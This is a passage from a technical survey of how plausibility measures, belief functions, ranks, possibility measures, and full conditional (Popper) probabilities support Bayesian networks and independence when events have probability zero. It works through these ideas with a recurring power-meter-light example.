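The fourth axiom corresponds to the distributive law. Shenoy and Shafer use the four axioms to derive an exact message-passing method for clusters of variables that form a suitable tree. Each message to a neighbour leaves out whatever that neighbour sent, so the method avoids the division by old messages used in junction-tree propagation.

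The tables need not contain conditional probabilities. Shenoy and Shafer thought earlier researchers had overemphasized them, since local computation requires only that the whole valuation factor into small pieces. *Beliefs in Markov Trees* (2017) calls the separation of local computation from conditional probability an important innovation but argues that, for a given joint distribution, no other kind of table allows a simpler arrangement of clusters than conditional distributions do.

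The contradiction between the meter and the light remains even without division. Shenoy and Shafer require every probability table to have at least one positive weight, and they leave a combination undefined if all its products are zero. Combining M=off and L=on with the original power network gives only zero products, so the combination is undefined.

Their other main example is the belief function, which spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities instead of single ones. Suppose a technician who is reliable 90 per cent of the time reports that the power is off. The set {off} gets weight 0.9, and {on, off} gets the remaining 0.1, because an unreliable report supports neither state. The degree of belief in a proposition is the total weight of the sets inside it, which is 0.9 for "off" and 0 for "on". Dempster's rule combines independent pieces of evidence by intersecting their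 sets and multiplying the weights, then drops the empty intersections and rescales the remaining weights to total 1. If a second technician, reliable 80 per cent of the time, reports that the power is on, belief in "off" falls to 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64, and belief in "on" rises to about 0.29. If both technicians were perfectly reliable, every intersection would be empty and the rule would be undefined.

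Belief functions therefore satisfy the axioms for local computation and have their own version of the zero problem. They fit less well into the usual form of a Bayesian network. According to *Dempsterian-Shaferian Belief Network From Data* (2018), a joint belief function does not split into conditional belief functions as the literature defines them.

### The laws of independence

Users of a network also want to read independences off its graph. The d-separation test depends on four laws, known as the semi-graphoid properties:

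- **Symmetry.** If X is independent of Y given Z, then Y is independent of X given Z.
- **Decomposition.** If X is independent of Y and W together given Z, then X is independent of Y given Z.
- **Weak union.** Under the same assumption, X is independent of Y given W and Z.
- **Contraction.** If X is independent of Y given Z, and of W given Y and Z, then X is independent of Y and W together given Z.

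Wilson (1994), in *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability*, looked for the weakest assumptions that produce these laws. His measures can take values in any set with one special value for "impossible" and another for "undefined". The values need not be numbers or even be ordered. Wilson makes a value given y undefined exactly when y is impossible, because "if y is impossible then conditioning on y doesn't make much sense".

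Wilson's most useful result for networks with zeros concerns intersection, the law that classically requires strictly positive probabilities. The result can be pictured on a board with a row for each state of the power and a column for each meter reading, with the squares for impossible combinations removed. He proved that intersection holds for these two variables if a chess rook can travel between any two remaining squares without landing on a removed one. In the original power network, only (on, on) and (off, off) remain, and the rook cannot move between them. The light could therefore be independent of the power given the meter, and of the meter given the power, yet depend on the pair. Making one kind of wrong reading possible connects the remaining squares, so the law can hold in a network that still has many zeros.

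Wilson also warns about relying on Intersection. His example uses a person's shoe size, their height in millimetres rounded down, and their height to the nearest millimetre. Someone who knows either height learns almost nothing more about shoe size from the other, so a modeller might declare shoe size conditionally independent of each height given the other. The two heights never differ by more than one millimetre, but the possible pairs are still connected by steps that change only one height at a time. Intersection then implies that shoe size is independent of height altogether, which is false.

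Symmetry was the hardest of the laws to obtain from simple assumptions. Wilson showed that it holds if some operation computes the value of "x and y" from the values of "x given y" and y, and if one can cancel a common factor from both sides of an equation. A general theory of networks therefore seemed to need a counterpart of multiplication.

### Plausibility measures and their addition

In 1992, Adnan Darwiche and Matthew Ginsberg proposed a theory with abstract degrees of belief and operations that resemble addition and multiplication. Friedman and Halpern (1995), in *Plausibility Measures*, began with less structure and added more only where a result required it. A plausibility measure assigns each event a value from a partially ordered set, and an event must be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. Two values may be incomparable, so a person need not say which of two events is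 more plausible.

Even this small requirement excludes some quantities. Friedman and Halpern's example is how happy a person would be to know only that the true world lies in a certain set. The person may be happier knowing that it is w than knowing that it is either w or w′, so a subset can have a higher value than the set that contains it.

An operation like addition exists if the plausibilities of two mutually exclusive events always determine the plausibility of their union. Friedman and Halpern show that the way values are grouped does not affect the result of this operation when the values belong to mutually exclusive events. Grouping can affect the result for other values, contrary to a claim in Darwiche and Ginsberg's paper.

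Belief functions have no such operation, because the degrees of belief in two disjoint events don't determine the degree of belief in their union. Suppose an electrician is certain that one of two fuses has blown but has no evidence about which. The degree of belief is 0 for each fuse and 1 for one or the other. The empty event also has belief 0, but the union of two empty events has belief 0, so the operation would have to combine 0 and 0 into both 1 and 0. This happens because a belief of 0 means a lack of evidence for an event, whereas a probability of 0 counts against it. Shenoy and Shafer's result still holds, because Dempster's rule combines whole assignments of weight to sets, not individual degrees of belief.

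### Halpern's conditions

Halpern's *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (2001) gave the fullest account of which measures work with a Bayesian network. Halpern writes ⊥ for the lowest plausibility and ⊤ for the highest. A plausibility measure assigns ⊥ to the empty event, ⊤ to the sure event W, and to each event a plausibility at least as high as that of any of its subsets.

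A conditional plausibility measure assigns a value Pl(U given V) to each event U in a family F and each condition V in a family F′. The events in F must include W and be closed under "or" and "not". F′ is a non-empty part of F, and if it contains V, it also contains every event in F that includes V. For every V in F′:

- Pl(∅ given V) = ⊥ and Pl(W given V) = ⊤.
- If U is a subset of U′, then Pl(U given V) ≤ Pl(U′ given V).
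- Pl(U given V) = Pl(U and V given V), so only the part of U inside V counts.

The measure is acceptable if, whenever Pl(U given V) is not ⊥, "U and V" can also be conditioned on. Popper's version of conditional probability has the same requirement, and Halpern calls the pair of families a Popper algebra.

An acceptable measure is algebraic if there are operations ⊕ and ⊗ that satisfy four conditions:

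- **Alg1.** If U and U′ exclude each other, Pl(U or U′ given V) = Pl(U given V) ⊕ Pl(U′ given V).
- **Alg2.** If "V and V′" is a condition, Pl(U and V given V′) = Pl(U given V and V′) ⊗ Pl(V given V′).
- **Alg3.** a ⊗ (b₁ ⊕ … ⊕ bₙ) = (a ⊗ b₁) ⊕ … ⊕ (a ⊗ bₙ).
- **Alg4.** If a ⊗ c ≤ b ⊗ c and c is not ⊥, then a ≤ b.

Alg2 generalises Rényi's second axiom, and Alg4 lets one cancel a common factor. Alg3 and Alg4 need to hold only for combinations of values that can arise in Alg1 and Alg2. The table lists the measures that Halpern shows to be algebraic.

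| Measure | ⊥ and ⊤ | ⊕ | ⊗ | Value of U given V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 and 1 | addition | multiplication | P(U and V) / P(V) |
| Ranks | ∞ and 0 | minimum | addition | κ(U and V) − κ(V) |
| Possibility, by division | 0 and 1 | maximum | multiplication | Poss(U and V) / Poss(V) |
| Possibility, ordinal | 0 and 1 | maximum | minimum | Poss(U and V) if that is below Poss(V), otherwise 1 |
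| Set of probability measures | 0 under every measure and 1 under every measure | addition, measure by measure | multiplication, measure by measure | the list of each measure's conditional probability |

A possibility measure gives each world a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "entirely possible", and gives an event the highest number among its worlds. Suppose a wrong meter with the power on has possibility 0.5, a stray light with the power off has 0.25, and the electrician sees M=off and L=on. The division rule and the ordinal rule both give P=on possibility 1. Division raises P=off to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, while the ordinal rule leaves it at 0.25. The ordinal rule uses only the order of the numbers, which suits people who think their ratios have no meaning. Spohn's ranks correspond closely to the division rule. Wilson converts a rank of k into a possibility of 2⁻ᵏ, so ranks 1 and 2 become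 the 0.5 and 0.25 in this example.

The ordinal rule shows why Halpern restricts Alg4. The minimum of 0.7 and 0.3 equals the minimum of 0.5 and 0.3, so in general one can't cancel the 0.3. But under Alg2 a value a is paired only with a larger second value, unless a is 1, so neither pair can arise. *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) adapted the structure so that both operations apply to every pair of values.

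### Sets of probabilities

People who cannot settle on one probability measure sometimes use a set of them. A common summary is the lower probability, the smallest probability that any measure in the set gives to an event. Lower probabilities satisfy the basic definition of a plausibility measure but have no ⊕. Suppose two experts consider four mutually exclusive faults:

| | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 | Fault 4 |
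|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second expert | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each fault has a lower probability of 0.1, but "fault 1 or 2" has a lower probability of 0.4 and "fault 3 or 4" has 0.2. The lower probabilities of two faults therefore don't determine the lower probability of their union.

Conditioning a lower probability on an event is also awkward when some measures assign that event probability zero. If every measure must give the event positive probability, very few events may qualify. The alternative is to ignore the measures that give it probability zero. Halpern's example has three worlds, a, b and c. One measure gives c probability 1, while the other gives a 2/3 and b 1/3. Before any evidence, a and b both have lower probability 0. After conditioning on c being false, only the second measure remains, so the lower probability of a rises to 2/3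 and that of b to 1/3.

Halpern keeps the whole list of probabilities instead of its minimum. One event then counts as at least as plausible as another only if every measure agrees. If a measure gives the condition probability zero, its place in the list gets a star for "undefined", and conditioning is possible as long as at least one measure gives the condition a positive probability. (All lists that contain only zeros and stars count as ⊥, and all lists that contain only ones and stars count as ⊤.)

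For the power network, one could put the original measure, with its zeros, in a set with two others. In the second, the meter errs once in 10,000 readings and the light comes on without power once in a million cases. The third swaps these figures. After M=off and L=on, the list for P=on is (\*, 0.9988, 0.079), where the asterisk means that the original measure no longer gives a value. The other two values differ sharply. The set keeps both, but it gives an answer only because someone added measures without the zeros.

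### From four conditions to a working network

Halpern counts U and V as independent given V′ if learning either one leaves the plausibility of the other unchanged, wherever the required condition belongs to F′. Earlier papers had required this in only one direction. The direction makes no difference with probability, but it does with ordinal possibility. Suppose the possibilities are 1 for no fault, 0.5 for a wrong meter alone, 0.3 for a stray light alone, and 0.3 for both. Learning that the meter is wrong leaves the possibility of a stray light at 0.3. Learning that there is a stray light raises the possibility of a wrong meter from 0.5 to 1, because both faults together are as possible as a stray light alone.

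Two events whose ordinal possibilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 can never be independent in Halpern's sense. Independence requires that learning of either event leave the other's possibility unchanged. An event's possibility is unchanged only if it equals the possibility of both events occurring together and is smaller than the other event's possibility, and two possibilities cannot each be smaller than the other. An ordinal version of the power network therefore cannot represent a wrong meter and a stray light as independent faults that are both unlikely but possible, so a measure can meet all of Halpern's conditions and still be a poor choice for diagnosing rare faults.

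Halpern's Theorem 4.5 is that this kind of independence obeys the four semi-graphoid laws in every algebraic measure. Symmetry holds by definition. The proof of decomposition shows what the algebra is for. Suppose X is independent of Y and W together given Z. For values y and z that can serve as conditions, one can split x into cases according to the value of W:

Pl(x given y, z) = the ⊕-sum over w of Pl(x given y, w, z) ⊗ Pl(w given y, z).

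Values w that cannot be conditioned on together with y and z have plausibility ⊥ and drop out. By assumption, the first factor is always Pl(x given z), so Alg3 lets us take it outside the sum. The sum is then the combined plausibility of all values of W, which is ⊤. Since Pl(x given z) ⊗ ⊤ equals Pl(x given z), learning y does not change the plausibility of x once z is known. The other direction needs only Alg1.

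Halpern proves contraction by using Alg2 to write the plausibility of "y and w" as a product and then replacing each factor with an equal one. He proves weak union by starting from two equal products and using Alg4 to cancel the shared factor Pl(w given z).

That cancellation is valid only if the factor is not ⊥. Halpern infers this from acceptability, but acceptability guarantees only that an event with a plausibility above ⊥ can be a condition, not that every condition has a plausibility above ⊥. The step is sound for what Halpern calls standard measures, where the conditions are exactly the events whose plausibility is not ⊥. All the measures in the table above are standard, so the theorem holds for them.

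Without that restriction the theorem can fail, even for probability. One example uses an ordered list of four measures, one each for no fault, a wrong meter, a stray light, and both faults. A switch is up with probability 0.5 under the first three measures and 0.9 under the last. By Halpern's definition, the state of the meter is then independent of the stray light and the switch together. But given a stray light, the switch is up with probability 0.5, or 0.9 if the meter is also wrong. Weak union would require these two probabilities to be equal.

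Three further theorems connect the laws with networks. Theorem 5.2 shows how to build a graph from a measure. The construction takes the variables in any order and draws arrows to each one from a smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. Every variable in the resulting graph is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The proof for probability uses only the four laws, so it also applies to any other measure that satisfies them.

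Wilson had shown how to recover the joint values of an existing measure from its tables. Halpern's Theorem 5.6 gives conditions under which tables specified directly, rather than derived from a measure, determine exactly one measure. Applying ⊗ to the matching table entries gives the plausibility of each complete setting, and combining these values with ⊕ gives the plausibility of any event. Pl(U given V) is the value that gives Pl(U and V) when multiplied by Pl(V), so the theorem needs a kind of division as well as operations whose results don't depend on order or grouping. Halpern lists eight conditions on the values and operations and admits that it is "somewhat surprising how many assumptions are required" for an argument that is simple with probability.

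If a set of variables Z d-separates X from Y in the graph, the four laws imply that X and Y are independent given Z in every algebraic measure that fits the graph. Conversely, by Theorem 5.10, if Z does not d-separate them, some measure of the chosen kind fits the graph and makes them dependent. To construct one, Halpern keeps only the arrows along one unblocked path and its links to Z. Variables without parents get two values that combine to ⊤, such as one half each for probability. A variable with one parent copies it, and a variable with two parents is 1 exactly when they differ, so no information is lost along the path. Every table entry for a variable with parents is ⊥ or ⊤, which means the standard proof that d-separation is complete uses a network with many zeros.

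### Evidence with the lowest plausibility

All these measures can run a network, so we can compare what happens to each when the meter shows "off" and the light is on. The middle column of the next table treats a wrong meter and a stray light as impossible. The last column uses the two error rates given earlier for probability, and both orders of those rates for the set. For ranks, a wrong meter has rank 1, a stray light has rank 2, and both states of the power start at 0. Each possibility is one half raised to the corresponding rank.

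| Measure | With both faults at ⊥ | With both faults above ⊥ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0/0 | P=on has probability 0.9988 |
| Ranks | ∞ − ∞ | P=on has rank 0, P=off has rank 1 |
| Possibility, by division | 0/0 | P=on has possibility 1, P=off has 0.5 |
| Set of probability measures | undefined under every measure | P=on has probabilities (0.9988, 0.079) |

Every measure fails in the middle column and succeeds in the last. The result depends on whether the designer reserved the lowest value for contradictions, so changing from probability to ranks or possibilities makes no difference by itself.

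When Halpern extends an unconditional measure to a conditional one, he leaves Pl(U given V) undefined if Pl(V) = ⊥, and he does so for every measure in the table. He also gives a construction that works for any unconditional plausibility measure. It assigns U given V the value ⊤ if "U and V" is as plausible as V, and ⊥ if "U and V" has plausibility ⊥. If V itself has plausibility ⊥, both conditions hold and ⊤ would have to equal ⊥, which is the general form of the 0/0 problem in probability.

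Theorem 5.6 covers only standard measures, so it doesn't fill the gap. Halpern notes that when a combination of parent values has plausibility ⊥, the table's entries for the child don't matter. An expert's entry for how the alarm behaves when meter and supply disagree is therefore still lost.

Ranks looked more capable in Spohn's theory because he did not let possible events have rank ∞, whereas Halpern follows Goldszmidt and Pearl in allowing it. If every entry in a kappa network is finite, we can condition on any logically possible event, but the same is true of a Bayesian network whose entries are all positive.

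A conditional plausibility measure also cannot have the empty event as a condition if ⊥ and ⊤ differ. Given the empty event, the sure event would need plausibility ⊤, but it would also need plausibility ⊥, because only the part of it inside the condition counts and that part is empty. An electrician who reads M=off and later M=on therefore gets no answer by conditioning on both, whichever measure the network uses, just as with a full Popper measure.

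### Null conditions and the product rule

Halpern's general definition permits conditioning on an event with plausibility ⊥, which he illustrates with a conditional probability measure. Example 4.9 in his paper has two worlds, a with probability 1 and b with probability 0. Every non-empty event can be conditioned on, so the probability of b given b is 1. This is a full Popper measure, and it satisfies all four algebraic conditions. Halpern's framework therefore allows conditioning on null events without giving up probability.

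The example also shows a flaw in the product test of independence, P(U and V) = P(U) × P(V). Halpern calls events that pass the general version of this test noninteracting. The event b passes the test with itself, since 0 = 0 × 0, yet learning b raises its probability from 0 to 1, so b depends on itself. The same happens in every non-standard algebraic measure, for any conditioning event whose plausibility is ⊥.

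Halpern proves that independence implies noninteraction in any algebraic measure. The converse holds if the measure is standard and common factors can be cancelled without restriction, as with probability, ranks, and possibility by division. A network that allows conditioning on null events therefore needs independence, the definition stated in terms of conditioning.

A coin example shows how the two tests differ for sets of measures. Someone tosses a coin twice, knowing that it has either two heads or two tails. One measure gives two heads probability 1, and the other gives two tails probability 1. The tosses pass the product test under each measure, although the first toss reveals the second. Under Halpern's definition they are dependent, because the probabilities of heads on the first toss change from (1, 0) to (1, \*) given heads on the second, which rules out the two-tails measure.

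Peter Walley pointed out to Halpern that this success depends on the zeros. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.01. Both measures remain possible after a head is observed, and the probability of heads on the other toss stays the same under each, so the tosses are independent by Halpern's definition. Yet a person who began with even odds between the two kinds of coin would raise the probability of a second head from 0.5 to about 0.98. Halpern concedes that the real problem is that this representation provides no way to learn which measure is correct. His definition improves on the product test when probabilities are zero, but it misses nearly the same dependence when those zeros are replaced by small positive numbers.

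### Networks for what is normal

Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, later used plausibility networks for a purpose to which probabilities were not naturally suited. The networks recorded which situations are more normal than others, since judgements about causes seem to depend on this. In an experiment they describe, a professor and an administrative assistant take the last two pens in an office, and the shortage causes a problem, but only the professor has broken a rule. Participants were much more willing to call the professor the cause, although the problem depended equally on both people.

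An ordering of all possible worlds soon becomes too large to write down. Five yes/no variables give 32 worlds, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ strict orderings. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore build the ordering from small tables of plausibilities. In their example of a forest fire, lightning is less typical than no lightning, and arson is less typical than no arson. Typically, a fire occurs exactly when there is lightning, arson or both. The tables need not specify how typical lightning is relative to arson, because plausibilities, unlike probabilities and ranks, can be incomparable.

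The table for the fire resembles the meter's table in the power network because the fire normally follows a fixed rule. But a world that breaks the rule, such as one with lightning and no fire, gets a low plausibility instead of ⊥. Halpern and Hitchcock give ⊥ only to the empty event, so one can condition on any non-empty set of worlds.

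## Bayesian networks that admit null events, 2001 to the 2020s

A full Popper measure satisfies Halpern's algebraic conditions, so a designer who wants to condition on M=off and L=on could keep probability and build the network on such a measure. Specifying the measure is difficult, because the graph and the tables together do not always determine it completely.

### Moves that nobody expects

Game theorists had already run into this problem. Suppose everyone expects a buyer to accept an offer. Whether the buyer should accept depends on how the seller would respond to a refusal, which depends on what the seller would then believe about the buyer. The refusal has probability zero, so the ratio formula doesn't give that belief. Halpern cites work on such cases going back to Reinhard Selten in 1965. Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel used lexicographic probabilities for them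 in 1991, and Peter Hammond used infinitesimals in 1994.

Games require conditioning on fewer events than networks do, namely each player's information sets, which describe what the player could know at each turn. If a player never forgets anything, any two of that player's information sets are nested or disjoint, so the sets form trees. Halpern proves that every countably additive conditional probability on such a family comes from some ordered list of measures, though often from more than one such list.

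Evidence in a network forms a tree only if the observations come in a fixed order. If the electrician always reads the meter first, the possible states of evidence are M=off, then M=off with L=on, and so on, each contained in the one before. If the electrician sometimes looks at the light first, either M=off or L=on can be the first evidence, and these events overlap without either containing the other. A network therefore usually needs the full measure.

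### Lists and infinitesimals compared

Conditioning a Popper measure on one event gives a single ordinary measure, which can't handle a further surprise. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel condition the whole list instead. They drop the measures that give the evidence probability zero and condition each of the others. Take the earlier list for the power network, in which a wrong meter is infinitely more credible than a stray light. After M=off it has three entries:

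1. The power and the light are off.
2. The power is on, the meter is wrong, and the light is on with probability 0.95.
3. The power is off and the light has its own supply.

Seeing L=on removes the first entry, and the electrician concludes, without going back to the original list, that the meter is wrong. A later reading of M=on removes the remaining entries, so lists also fail when one observation contradicts another.

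Halpern calls two representations equivalent if they rank every pair of real-valued bets the same way by expected value. When the set of worlds is finite, every list is equivalent to some measure with infinitesimals, and vice versa. Lists whose measures do not overlap also correspond one to one with Popper measures.

Infinitesimals can express more than lists when the set of worlds is infinite. Suppose every natural number has the same infinitesimal probability ε, so that a bet on seven numbers is better than a bet on six. Halpern shows that no list yields the same preferences, for the same reason that no list can generate Stalnaker's Popper measure on the natural numbers.

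Even in finite cases, two measures can rank all bets the same way but disagree about independence. Suppose a wrong meter has probability ε and a stray light ε². If the faults are independent, both occur together with probability ε³. A measure that gives the pair ε⁴ makes the faults dependent, but it ranks all bets the same way because the pair is still infinitely less likely than any other outcome. Both measures correspond to the same list, so the list can't distinguish them. Halpern suggests that game theorists' proposed definitions of independence are perhaps best understood in terms of infinitesimals.

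### What independence should mean

A network built on a full Popper measure needs a definition of independence that accounts for null events. The computer scientist Fabio Cozman and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld examined candidate definitions in work published in 2009. Cozman's *Independence for Sets of Full Conditional Probabilities, Sets of Lexicographic Probabilities* reports the results and proposes another definition.

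Several of the definitions refer to the layers of the measure, which are the sets of settings covered by each measure in its non-overlapping list, numbered from 0. An event's layer number is that of the first layer it overlaps. The example that made weak union fail for Halpern's definition has four layers:

| Layer | Meter | Stray light | Probability that the switch is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | no | 0.5 |
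| 1 | wrong | no | 0.5 |
| 2 | right | yes | 0.5 |
| 3 | wrong | yes | 0.9 |

Epistemic independence requires that learning any value of one variable, null or not, leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. For a full measure this amounts to Halpern's definition, so it violates weak union in the same way. The meter is independent of the stray light and the switch taken together, but not of the switch given a stray light.

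Hammond proposed a stricter test, which also compares the probabilities of one variable given any further event about that variable. One such event is the presence of a stray light, given which the switch depends on the meter. Under Hammond's definition, the meter is therefore not independent of the pair, and weak union holds. But the same table now violates contraction, because the meter is independent of the switch, and independent of the stray light given the switch, but not independent of the pair.

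Two logically connected events can count as independent under either definition. Suppose a report form allows at most one of two fuses to be listed as blown, and each listing has probability zero. If fuse 1 is listed, fuse 2 cannot be, but fuse 2's absence already had probability 1, so no probability changes. Giulianella Coletti and Romano Scozzafava solved this by comparing layer numbers as well as probabilities. The listing of fuse 2 has a finite layer number if fuse 1 is not listed and an infinite one if it is, so the two listings are dependent. Barbara Vantaggi extended the test from events to variables, where it again violates weak union.

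Cozman and Seidenfeld's "full" independence combines Hammond's test with the requirement that layer numbers add:

layer(x and y given z) = layer(x given z) + layer(y given z).

This forces the joint measure into rectangular blocks, each pairing the values of X at one depth with the values of Y at one depth. Probabilities multiply within a block, and the block's depth is the sum of the two depths. When two blocks fall in the same layer, nothing fixes their relative weight. Full independence still violates contraction, because the layer numbers in the switch example already add in this way.

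Adding layer numbers is also less reliable than adding ranks. Suppose that, with the power off, a meter reads slightly wrong with probability ε and wildly wrong with probability ε³, while a stray light independently has probability ε². A wild reading and a stray light together then have probability ε⁵. The exponents that occur are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, but a full measure numbers its layers without gaps, from 0 to 4. The wild reading has layer number 3 and the stray light 2, but the pair has 4 instead of 5, so the test wrongly classifies the two independent faults as dependent. Spohn's ranks keep the gap at 4, so the pair gets rank 5, the sum of the two separate ranks.

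Intersection fails for all the definitions so far. For example, suppose a seal is broken with probability zero, and the power and the meter always agree unless something even less credible than a broken seal happens. Both are on with probability 0.9 if the seal is intact and 0.5 if it is broken. Once either the state of the power or the meter reading is known, the seal provides no information about the other, even though it is informative about the pair.

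Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny call two variables independent if the full measure is the limit of ordinary, strictly positive measures under which the variables are independent. This definition also violates contraction. Cozman's own proposal, layer independence, requires that layer numbers add and that probabilities multiply within each layer. It satisfies all four semi-graphoid laws, and Cozman knows of no other definition for full measures that takes layers into account and satisfies all four.

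Layer independence achieves this by counting some variables as independent even though learning one changes the probability of the other. Suppose the switch is up with probability 0.5 when the meter is right (layer 0) and 0.9 when it is wrong (layer 1). Each layer contains only one state of the meter, so the probabilities within it multiply automatically, and the layer numbers add. The meter and the switch are therefore independent by Cozman's definition, although learning that the meter is wrong raises the probability of the switch being up from 0.5 to 0.9. The ordinary product test has the same defect, which was the reason for seeking a stronger definition.

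| Definition | What it requires | Semi-graphoid law it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | learning a value changes no probability | weak union |
| Hammond's | the same, given any further event about the other variable | contraction |
| Coletti, Scozzafava and Vantaggi's | unchanged probabilities and unchanged layer numbers | weak union |
| Full | Hammond's test, and layer numbers add | contraction |
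| Kohlberg and Reny's | a limit of positive product measures | contraction |
| Layer | a product within each layer, and layer numbers add | none |

D-separation relies on all four laws. Hammond's definition breaks one, so a designer who uses it may read an independence off the graph that doesn't hold under the measure.

Cozman points out another problem with lexicographic lists whose measures overlap. Repeating a measure changes no preference but renumbers everything after it, so tests based on layer numbers become meaningless. However, overlapping lists can preserve information that full measures discard. If the stray light is left out of the switch example, the full measure for the meter and the switch contains only layers 0 and 1 and loses the figure of 0.9, which a list can keep as a later entry.

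### Assessing only what one knows

Coletti, Scozzafava and Vantaggi work in the tradition of de Finetti, who let a person state only the conditional probabilities they have opinions about, rather than a complete measure. Some of these may be conditioned on null events. The statements are coherent if at least one full conditional probability agrees with all of them. *An independence concept under plausibility function* (Mastroleo and Vantaggi, 2007) applies this idea to belief functions. In that theory, the plausibility of A is 1 minus the degree of belief in not-A, a narrower notion than Halpern's plausibility measures.

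Checking coherence means solving a series of systems of linear equations and inequalities. A solution to the first system gives one plausibility function that agrees with all the statements. Any conditions to which this function gives plausibility zero go into a second system, whose solution gives another function, and so on. In one of their examples there are five exclusive possibilities, and the first function gives plausibility zero to "1 or 5". The second function gives possibility 1 a plausibility of 0.7 and possibility 5 a plausibility of 0.8. Someone who learns that either 1 or 5 is true should then believe 1 to degree 0.2 and 5 to degree 0.3, with the remaining 0.5 undecided between them.

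An event's zero-layer is the number of the first function in the series that gives it positive plausibility. Mastroleo and Vantaggi describe it as a measure of "how much" a null event is null. Zero-layers obey the same rules as Spohn's ranks, but they follow from the person's conditional judgements, whereas Spohn starts from the ranks. Several series of functions may agree with the same judgements, but Mastroleo and Vantaggi prove that they all give the same result on independence.

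Their definition of independence has an extra clause because an unconditional plausibility, unlike a probability, need not be an average of the conditional ones. If each combination of A or not-A with B or not-B has a weight of 1/5, and "no information" has the last 1/5, the plausibility of A is 3/5, but it is 2/3 given B and also 2/3 given not-B. Comparing only the two conditional values would make A independent of B, although learning whether B is true changes the plausibility of A. The extra clause therefore requires both values to equal the unconditional one.

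### Two zeros and no comparison

Even with an agreed definition of independence, the power network's tables don't determine the answer for M=off and L=on. Either the meter is wrong, which has probability 0 in the meter's table, or the light is stray, which has probability 0 in the light's table, and the tables don't specify how these two zeros compare. P=on has probability 1 if the wrong meter lies in the earlier layer and 0 if the stray light does. If they share a layer, any value in between is possible, depending on the missing ratio δ/γ. All these measures agree with the tables and make meter and light independent given the power in the epistemic, Hammond, full, and Kohlberg and Reny senses.

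Cozman gives an even smaller case, with two independent variables that each have one value of probability zero. In the power network, these values would correspond to a wrong meter and a stray light. If exactly one of the two has occurred, the probability that it is the wrong meter can be anything from 0 to 1.

Layer independence narrows the choice. If the meter's two kinds of error, showing "off" with the power on and "on" with the power off, have the same layer number, a stray light must have a different one, because with the power off a shared layer would contain both a wrong meter without a stray light and a stray light without a wrong meter, and the two would not be independent within it. P=on must therefore have probability 0 or 1 after the clash. If the two kinds of meter error have different layer numbers, intermediate values are possible again, though nothing about meters or lights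 justifies this difference.

Many other queries with null evidence do have a single answer. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) makes this point about networks built on full conditional measures, where the tables always determine the unconditional probabilities and often the conditional ones. In the power network, epistemic independence gives L=on probability 0.95 given P=on and M=off, although P=on and M=off never occur together. An alarm that sounds with probability 0.99 when meter and supply disagree can also keep that figure, because the full measure, unlike the joint distribution, can specify that probability.

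To settle the remaining queries, the designer has to specify more about the zeros than their order from most to least credible. Suppose a second, independent meter also shows "off" while the light is on. Either the power is on and both meters are wrong, or the power is off and there is one stray light. Specifying that one wrong meter is infinitely more credible than a stray light does not determine whether two wrong meters are also infinitely more credible than a stray light.

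Assigning a number to each zero solves this problem. If a wrong meter is of order ε and a stray light of order ε³, then two wrong meters, at order ε², are more probable than a stray light, so the power is on. If a stray light is also of order ε², the answer depends on the coefficients too. A designer who completes a full Popper network this way gives each zero entry a rank and a coefficient, the combination of ranks and probabilities that Spohn sketched in 1988. This takes one pair for every zero in the tables, far fewer than one for every complete setting of the variables. A program can still compute locally, because it multiplies by adding ranks and multiplying coefficients, and it adds by keeping the terms of lowest rank.

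### Whether to ask for more numbers

Wheeler and Cozman, in *On the Imprecision of Full Conditional Probabilities*, argue that this gap is a problem for anyone who takes conditional probability as basic and also holds that every probability should have a precise value. They credit the observation about Bayesian networks to Cozman's 2013 journal article, and a related observation to Kohlberg and Reny.

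Their first example has no independence assumptions. Someone tosses a fair coin that can also land on its edge, with probability zero. The edge is half amber and half blue. If the coin lands heads, the person tosses a second coin whose edge is one third amber and two thirds blue. If it lands tails, the second coin's edge is two thirds amber and one third blue, and if it lands on its edge, the second coin is like the first. This describes each toss completely, but given that exactly one of the two tosses landed on an edge, the probability that the first was heads and the second landed on blue can still be anything from 0 to 2/3.

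It is 0 if an edge on the first toss is infinitely more credible than one on the second. It is 2/3 if an edge after heads is infinitely more credible than any other single edge. It is 1/3 if edges on the second toss are equally credible after heads and after tails, and infinitely more credible than one on the first. In an ordinary model with small positive probabilities, such comparisons would follow from the numbers already in the model.

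The second example is a Bayesian network that philosophers of science use to study how one theory reduces to another. It has two hypotheses, H and K, each with probability one half. The network's original designers avoided probabilities of 0 and 1 to prevent "technical complications". Wheeler and Cozman use these values, so that evidence A occurs exactly when H is true, C exactly when K is true, and B exactly when both H and K are true. They then suppose that someone observes A and C but not B, which these probabilities rule out.

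Whether H is true now depends on which piece of evidence is wrong. If C is by far the most likely to be wrong, H has probability 1, and if A is, H has probability 0. If A and C are equally likely to be wrong, and B much less so, H has probability 1/2. Wheeler and Cozman check these cases against the four main kinds of independence and conclude that none of the four determines a unique value. Putting infinitesimals in the tables can produce any of the three answers, depending only on which exponents the designer chooses.

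A defender of precise probabilities can reply that the model is unfinished and that somebody should supply the missing comparisons. Wheeler and Cozman object that modellers normally calculate these quantities and don't expect to judge them. They also doubt that a symmetry rule could supply them, because the possible measures differ in the number of layers as well as in their order. This is a good objection to the claim that a full Popper measure needs only the usual tables. It has less force against asking an engineer whether a meter or a light is more likely to be at fault, because engineers can often answer that question.

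They also argue that demanding a precise value can commit people to opinions they don't hold, since under layer independence H could not have probability 1/2. But they show this only for the model they consider. Suppose instead that layer 1 contains errors in B when H is true and errors in A when H is false, layer 2 contains errors in A when H is true and errors in B when H is false, and layer 4 contains errors in C. If the layer numbers of combined errors add and each layer has a uniform distribution, all the required layer independences hold and H has probability exactly 1/2.

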